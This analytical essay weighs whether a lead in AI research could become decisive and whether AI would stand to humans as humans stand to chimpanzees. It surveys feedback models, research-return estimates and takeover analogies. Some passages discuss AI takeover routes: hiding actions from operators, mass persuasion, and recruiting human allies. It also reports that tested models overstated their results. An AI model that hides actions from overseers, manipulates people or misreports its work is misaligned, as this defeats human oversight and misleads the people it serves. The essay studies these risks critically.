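In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent AI would gain such an advantage, and thought the answer depended mainly on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it.

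If the transition to superintelligence took days, the leader would probably finish before any rival had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, since ideas would have time to spread. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months or years could have either outcome. Current leads of zero to six months would be long relative to a transition of days but trivial relative to one of decades.

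The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this lead didn't result in domination. It had few bombs at first, and using them to stop the Soviet programme would have meant starting another huge war. Bostrom considered whether an AI project might be less restrained than a government. Restraint was one obstacle in the American case, but even a willing government would also have had to defeat the Soviet army in Europe.

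The argument for a decisive lead in AI depends on the possibility that a better AI could help its developer build an even better one, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design the next bomb.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Let A be a developer's capability in AI research, measured on a ratio scale, such as how much research its AI systems can do in a day on a fixed set of chips. (ECI points won't do here, since their ratios mean nothing.) In the simplest model of the feedback,

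growth in A per month = c × A^r

where c is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. When r is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, each takes less time, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, called the blow-up. No real system can do that, so the formula must fail before then, but it may describe part of the approach.

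Suppose a second developer follows the same path four months later. The gap stays at four months whatever r is, but the ratio of the first developer's capability to the second's shrinks if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and grows if r is above 1.

With r = 2, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until the blow-up. Suppose the follower is four months behind. When the leader has 12 months left, the follower has 16, so the leader is 16/12, or 1.33, times as capable. When the leader has one month left, the follower has five, so the leader is 5 times as capable. With one week left, the leader would be about 18 times as capable.

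The table compares four values of r. In each case, the leader's capability is initially doubling about every eight months.

| r | Leader's capability ÷ follower's at the start | 11 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5.00 |

The speed of a runaway depends heavily on r, and a value slightly above 1 isn't enough for a quick one. With r = 1.17, the ratio takes almost five years to reach 5.

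A lead can also become more valuable without any blow-up. If automation suddenly made research three times as fast, a company that automated four months before its rivals would make as much progress in those four months as it used to make in a year. That is about 14 ECI points, the current gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### How strong the feedback is

Researchers usually estimate a slightly different number from r. They ask how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Call this the return to research, ρ. If AI does all the research, and twice the capability means twice the research effort, then

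r = 2 − 1/ρ

Both numbers therefore cross 1 at the same point. Under the formula, r = 2 is an extreme case because it requires ρ to be infinite, which would mean that new ideas never get harder to find.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a study for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a median of 1.2 for ρ and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median gives r = 1.17, as in the table's third row, and the ends of the range give −0.5 and 1.7. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

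Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) estimated ρ from the history of several kinds of software. The estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented, and above 1 for computer vision, with a lot of uncertainty. These figures are based on the work of human researchers in other fields, so they are only a rough guide to AI systems working on AI.

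The biggest objection is that research also needs computing power. A company with a million AI researchers still has to run experiments, and its chips can run only so many at once. If experiments are the bottleneck, doubling the number of researchers may achieve very little. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four leading AI developers. They found that researchers could easily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the best models. I don't think anyone knows whether r would be above 1.

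The feedback has clearly started, though. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

A 46% success rate would make research about 1.9 times as fast if such tasks made up all of research and the agents' successes took no human time, because staff would have to do only the other 54% of the work. The actual speed-up depends on how much time people spend choosing tasks, checking results and waiting for experiments.

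AI seems to be much weaker at finding new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent. Hong found that on more ordinary work, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

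These results suggest that AI is speeding up parts of the research at leading companies while people still supply many of the important ideas. The model with r above 1 describes a later stage, in which AI does nearly everything. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so evidence from late 2026 may soon be out of date.

### What closes leads and what might keep them open

The model also leaves out what the follower learns from the leader, which in practice is a lot. Researchers publish ideas and change employers, and rivals can learn where to look even from a bare announcement that something works. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is much cheaper than discovering everything themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only 130 days after a closed model first reached the same score, by Raschka's measure.

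Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly leads close by examining 47 occasions when a developer's new release improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Over the year, the gain shrank from the equivalent of six months of ordinary progress to a little over two. The rate is imprecise, but the tendency for rivals to catch up appears to have been much stronger than any tendency for leads to grow. The gap for open-weight models also narrowed on this scale between early 2024 and May 2026, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations, or from about nine months to four and a half.

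On a logarithmic scale, the lead in the r = 1.17 row grows by only about a sixth over 11 months. Rivals would more than cancel that growth if they kept catching up at anything like the rate Zhang and colleagues found. But if r were near 2, the lead would soon grow faster than ideas could leak.

The limited supply of chips should also hold leaders back. The leading companies depend on the same few chip manufacturers, and a better AI can't quickly build a factory. But a company that already has far more chips than its rivals can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so scarcity could help it stay ahead.

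Automation might also stop some of the leaks. Automated researchers don't take jobs with competitors, and a company that used its best model only internally would give rivals no answers to train on. But it would lose the revenue from selling that model, which is a serious loss when developers need so much money for chips. Rivals could also catch up through theft, which becomes more tempting as the lead becomes more valuable.

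Differences in investment could also widen a lead. When Zhang and colleagues simulated competition between two companies, a company 0.3 standard deviations behind invested almost nothing, while one 0.3 standard deviations ahead kept pace with the frontier. But when they modelled separate releases instead of continuous investment, the companies took turns in the lead, which looks more like what Anthropic and OpenAI did in November.

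A lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader had research feedback well above r = 1, or a very large one-off speed-up, and kept its methods secret. The leader would also have to turn better software into power over people who have armies, factories and laws before rivals reached the same level a few months later. Today's leads bring customers and revenue, and rivals have usually closed more than half of them within a year.

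## Whether AI would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees

A developer that falls behind can release a better model a few months later. People can't upgrade their brains in the same way, so if AI gained a lead over humanity, it might keep it, as humans have kept theirs over chimpanzees. The argument from that comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains differ only slightly from chimpanzee brains in design.
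2. That difference gave humans control over chimpanzees.
3. AI can exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, or by more.
4. So AI would gain control over humans.

### Versions of the argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he thinks ours could depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. In a later TED talk, he compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 word symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. CSER, a research centre on existential risk, quotes his forecast from the talk that AI will need many years of work to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and will pass Witten moments later.

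Yudkowsky mostly uses the comparison to test objections. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) is his answer to an essay by François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles. Chollet had argued that a mind can do only what its body, surroundings and culture allow. Yudkowsky replied that this was also true of chimpanzees, and it didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter. Chollet had also pointed out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same reasoning, the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets would prove that no human can reach the Moon.

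These replies work well against claims that much greater intelligence is impossible or useless. They don't show that AI would gain control, because AI could still be safe for other reasons.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power" (the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*). According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), they conclude that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival.

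### How small the difference in brains is

Bostrom argues that the difference between humans and other apes is small because it had little time to evolve. Only about 250,000 generations separate us from our last common ancestor with the bonobo Kanzi, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. He concludes that relatively minor changes took us from using broken branches to building intercontinental missiles.

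Yudkowsky thinks the difference is larger. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he attributes most of it to better mental algorithms rather than brain size. He argues that if a fourfold enlargement of an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have got there much sooner. But he thinks the genetic change was modest, since natural selection adds useful genes slowly.

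These views are compatible, because a few genetic changes can have large effects on how a brain grows. But the number of generations or genes doesn't measure how different two designs are, just as the number of edits to a program doesn't measure how differently it behaves. The evidence does support the claim that evolution got from an ape's brain to a human one without a long redesign.

Katja Grace doubts that the comparison with chimpanzees tells us much about AI. In her AI Impacts list of counterarguments, she notes that the important changes may have been ones that helped our ancestors communicate, which AI systems can already do. Even if there was one powerful improvement in thinking, AI researchers won't necessarily find its equivalent just as their systems reach human level. They could have found it already, or could find it much later.

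### Whether intelligence gave humans control

Grace's main objection is that humans get their power from shared knowledge and coordination, which is why Alice, the Stone Age genius in her example, is much less powerful than an average person today. An AI as smart as one person, with no society to draw on, should therefore be about as powerful as Alice.

An AI somewhat smarter than any person would still be far weaker than a whole society. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they knew. Grace concludes that people who expect one slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons on its own are confusing an individual's abilities with a society's.

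AI systems, however, needn't work alone. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. A hundred thousand copies of one good AI scientist would be a large research programme. They would start with most of what people have written down, and each could pass on what it learned without years of teaching.

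Grace's argument therefore changes what AI would need to gain control, but doesn't show that AI couldn't gain it. Copies of an AI need computers to run on, and some work needs much more than scientists. Most of the Manhattan Project's money, for example, went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Some knowledge also isn't written down. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from its designers' thinking without having a written account of it.

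Yudkowsky thinks human societies are less formidable than you would expect from their size, because people combine their thinking inefficiently. For example, in 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team called the World and won after 62 moves and four months. More than 50,000 people took part in the team, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them.

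The game is weaker evidence than it looks. The World's discussions were public, so Kasparov could read its plans. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the team played far better than its best individual members, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. The result supports Grace's view as much as Yudkowsky's, because thousands of people using a crude voting system nearly matched the best player alive.

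Individual intelligence may still have been important. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, even after a million years. If power depends on intelligence and culture the way a field's area depends on its length and width, nobody can say what share each contributed.

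### A sample of one

Humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no general rule among other pairs that the smarter animal wins. Chimpanzees, for example, haven't reshaped the forest to keep out the leopards that sometimes kill them. Grace also notes that elephants don't rule over gnats.

Defenders can answer that humans crossed a threshold no other animal has crossed, so comparisons between species below it are irrelevant. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument. If a gap in intelligence brings control only when it crosses a threshold, an AI might be smarter than us and still not control us, just as chimpanzees are smarter than leopards but don't control them.

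Greater intelligence doesn't always help in a conflict either. Another commenter describes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who commits to going straight, and makes sure the other knows it, can beat a cleverer opponent, whose best response is to swerve. People with a credible plan to shut down their data centres, even if doing so would badly harm them, could deter a much smarter AI, though an AI could make credible threats too.

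Corporations are a better test than elephants, because they already pursue goals and can do things no individual can. Grace observes that most of the usual argument for catastrophe still seems to apply if one replaces "AI" with "corporation". Yet people have kept corporations roughly under control. As Grace anticipates, the comparison is limited because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to the police. An AI system that needed no human staff would lack that restraint.

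### Whether the step can happen again

Vinding accepts that humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees but argues that this came from two steps that nobody can repeat. Humans went from no symbolic language to one that can express physics, and from no cumulative technology to technology that keeps improving. A later mind could refine our theories or harvest more energy, but it couldn't be the first to have theories or to harvest energy outside its own body.

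He also denies that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to animals. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can reason abstractly about minds very different from their own. Ramez Naam adds that physics, economics and game theory would apply even to a computer the size of a solar system.

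This is a good argument against the idea that AI would be completely beyond our understanding, but a weaker one against the idea that we would lose to it. A chess player can know exactly how a chess program works, including its search method and hardware, and still lose every game. General principles limit what an opponent can do, but they rarely let us predict which move it will make.

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in 1517 who sees the design of a modern air conditioner but can't recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. So people can fail to see a threat even when they have the plans for it. But a curious person in 1517 could have learned the principle in an afternoon, whereas no chimpanzee could. AI might have the advantage over us that we have over people in 1517, which would be large but different in kind from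 our advantage over chimpanzees.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also addresses the objection that big steps happen only once. Yudkowsky agrees that humans crossed important thresholds, but he finds it hard to believe that such a young species has crossed all of them, or that we are 99% of the way past the ones we have crossed. Unlike people, AI systems might be able to copy a complete skill from one mind to another, add processing capacity when a problem is hard, and rewrite how they think.

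The strongest argument for Vinding's view is that the first small amount of knowledge sharing could matter more than all later improvements in sharing. Yudkowsky describes a case where a thousand individuals who can pass on 1% of what they know outperform a hundred million who can pass on nothing, but a thousand who can pass on everything can't outperform a hundred million who pass on 1%. But in the simple model of copying errors, going from 90% to 99% accuracy multiplies the spread of a skill by the same factor as going from zero to 90%. Which model fits AI better depends on whether lost knowledge still holds humanity back. Now that we have libraries and the internet, the limit may be how many people have time to use the knowledge already available.

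Human evolution provides some evidence that greater intelligence kept benefiting our ancestors. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, selection can favour either a smaller brain or more thinking. Our ancestors' brains grew, so the benefits of extra thinking must have outweighed its drawbacks. Yudkowsky concedes that we can't calculate from this how much a still larger brain would achieve. The growth also stopped long ago, either because larger heads made birth too dangerous or because the benefits levelled off.

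Speed is the clearest way in which AI could go far beyond us. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. It would still have to wait for the world, as astronomers wait for time on a telescope. But Yudkowsky notices that most laboratories close at night, which they wouldn't do if their equipment were the main limit on progress. (Many experiments do run overnight without anyone there, so this overstates how much depends on thinking.)

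### What evolution implies about speed

People also use the comparison with chimpanzees to argue that AI will improve suddenly. Humans became far more capable within a few million years, after hundreds of millions of years of slow progress, so AI might make a similar jump. This inference is separate from the one about control, because AI could gain control gradually, or improve suddenly without gaining any control.

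The best-known reply is the 2018 post "Takeoff speeds" by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. Passing on knowledge greatly benefits a group but may bring little benefit to the individual who does it. Once selection began to favour these skills, they could improve quickly because easy improvements were still available. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

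Smooth growth can still be fast. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers that he expects ordinary growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

He objects that nearly the same technology needn't have nearly the same effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment, and they have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. He also describes how a smooth improvement could change behaviour abruptly. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well, while one that could hide all of them might misbehave. Simple arithmetic is consistent with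 this. If a plan has 100 steps that must each be hidden independently, raising the chance of hiding each step from 95% to 99.9% raises the chance of hiding them all from 0.6% to 90%.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took a middle position. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, offers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and gives rough odds on which matters most:

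| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's odds | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't useful until a species has other skills | 40% | Progress could be sudden |
| Evolution didn't select for it directly | 45% | Christiano is right about evolution |
| It is too complex to evolve without other skills | 15% | Progress could be sudden |

Even if evolution overlooked something simple, Ngo thinks AI developers could do the same. Many of them dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. If developers miss an idea while computing power keeps growing, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, instead of training directly for the ability that matters.

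Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo had mistaken the reason for the jump. Shah argued that it happened because evolution hadn't been selecting for culture, not because evolution was bad at producing it. He compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then learns abstract algebra quickly because a physics problem requires it, so that their algebra improves suddenly but their physics doesn't. Shah would expect smooth progress in AI even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, provided they kept judging AI by its usefulness.

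Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the two views, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilization. Shah thought the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as our ancestors' was.

The record of AI so far fits Shah and Christiano better. Overall scores have risen fairly steadily, though some skills, such as competitive programming, have jumped within a year. But this record covers abilities that developers measure and try to improve. It is weak evidence about the ability to hide actions from operators, which developers don't want AI to have.

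A related argument is that evolution built human learning, which then far outran evolution, so training might build something inside an AI that outruns training. Quintin Pope rejects this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that for most of the past, what an animal learned died with it, until culture let humans pass on what they learned. AI training doesn't have the same waste to eliminate. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo similarly said that part of the human jump came from a sharp cultural shift that won't occur when people train AI. A smaller shift is still possible, for instance if AI systems that now start each task afresh began to keep and share everything they learned.

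### People with tools

Grace thinks AI should be compared with people using the best available tools, including AI, rather than with people's unaided brains. An AI that produced pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using AI tools in late 2022. She expects independent AI to keep an advantage in quick tasks, where using a tool takes too long, but the time spent reaching for a calculator doesn't matter for a large decision.

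A commenter on her list replies that if AI is better than a person, two AIs working together should be better than a person and an AI. This happened in chess, where people working with programs could once beat programs alone but now add little. People may stay useful for longer in tasks where nobody can state the goal precisely or check the result automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison with unaided people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, so a computer can far outperform them. Medical research is limited by what nobody knows yet, and writing by something intrinsic to the task. He expects AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly.

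In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, and both rest on their view that people are already close to the limit at these tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares people and AI at forecasting using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record) scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In a straight-line projection, AI would match superforecasters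 around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

To refute the prediction, AI would have to do meaningfully better than the superforecasters, not just catch up with them. GPT-4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its score can't show whether those models have passed the superforecasters. The results of 2025 were consistent with the prediction, but the trend was against it.

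The prediction about persuasion already looked doubtful in 2025. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence their answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, but Claude was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. The study doesn't fully refute the prediction, because the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and little money was at stake, whereas persuading someone to give up their savings or betray their employer is much harder.

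Even a narrow advantage in persuasion could matter if AI can use it often enough. Suppose a skilled campaigner persuades 5 people in every 100 and an AI persuades 6. The two would be hard to tell apart in single conversations. But if the campaigner talks to 10,000 people and copies of the AI talk to 10 million, the campaigner wins 500 supporters and the AI wins 600,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the limits of persuasion in each conversation and still underestimate the total effect. Their best reply is that other people could use AI to argue back.

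### Small forces that conquered empires

Some people think the Spanish conquests are a better analogy than chimpanzees. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in the 2020 post "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" that a small group with modest advantages can defeat a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Their advantages were steel, horses, experience of other conquests, and skill at exploiting local divisions, rather than better brains.

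The historian Matthew Restall had already attacked the traditional story in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, especially from Tlaxcala, fought beside Cortés, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. The Incas had just fought a civil war. On this account, a few hundred Spaniards joined a much larger conflict and then took it over, rather than conquering an empire by themselves.

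Kokotajlo's third case is a partial answer to the point about disease. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 without the help of an epidemic. But these were ports that ships could supply and defend, and the Portuguese didn't conquer the great inland states. Cortés was dangerous partly because he could win allies, and an AI could also look for people who wanted its help against their rivals.

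The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Failed expeditions are less famous, and anyone who counts only the successes will greatly overestimate a small force's chances. Two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba reached the same region with about 110 men and similar weapons. Maya fighters killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led some 300 men into Florida, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived.

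The conquests show that control can change hands within a few years without any gap in intelligence, but not how likely this is. They also suggest that social division, which the chimpanzee analogy leaves out, is a warning sign, because a divided society is much easier to take over than a united one.

### Where AI differs from a new species

| | Humans and chimpanzees | AI and humans | Effect on AI's chance of control |
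|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Humans had to build up their culture | AI begins with human culture | Raises it |
| Reproduction | A new adult takes many years | A new copy takes minutes, if computers are available | Raises it |
| Speed of thought | Roughly similar | AI can be much faster | Raises it where thinking is the main limit |
| Origin | Chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved | People design, train and test AI | Lowers it |
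| Dependence | Humans need nothing from chimpanzees | AI needs chips and electricity that people supply | Lowers it while this lasts |
| Property and rights | Chimpanzees never owned what humans needed | People own AI systems and decide what they may do | Lowers it |
| Awareness | Chimpanzees couldn't foresee the outcome | People can discuss the danger and prepare | Lowers it |

The most important of these differences, which Bostrom recognizes, is that we have the advantage of making the first move. People can try to choose what AI wants, as chimpanzees couldn't with humans, though they may fail. They can also refuse to use systems they don't trust. Grace thinks AI systems will lose jobs and influence because of this distrust wherever people with simpler tools can do nearly as well.

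These protections are not permanent. A company removes several of them at once if it gives its AI control of money, staff and computers to keep up with competitors. In Grace's example, Charlotte is more intelligent than David but has fewer resources. Grace says she knows of no reason to assume that Charlotte will end up with more control. But David may lose his advantage in resources if he hands Charlotte more of them every year because she manages them well.

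### Which premises survive

The premise about brains holds in a weak form. Evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one fairly quickly, though nobody can measure how different the designs are. Better brains made human power possible, but much of that power came from shared knowledge, large populations and tools, so the premise about control doesn't hold as stated.

AI could plausibly exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, but this is unproven. AI already far exceeds people in some fields, and there is no good reason to think human brains are near a limit. But the gap between humans and chimpanzees includes language and culture, which people already have, so an equally large gap between AI and humans would have to consist of something else, such as speed, perfect copying or new ways of thinking.

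For AI to stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, AI systems would also have to pursue control, or at least goals that conflict with ours, and people would have to give them the necessary resources or fail to stop them from taking those resources. Human evolution is poor evidence for either premise, because people build, train and use AI systems, while chimpanzees had no such role in the development of humans.
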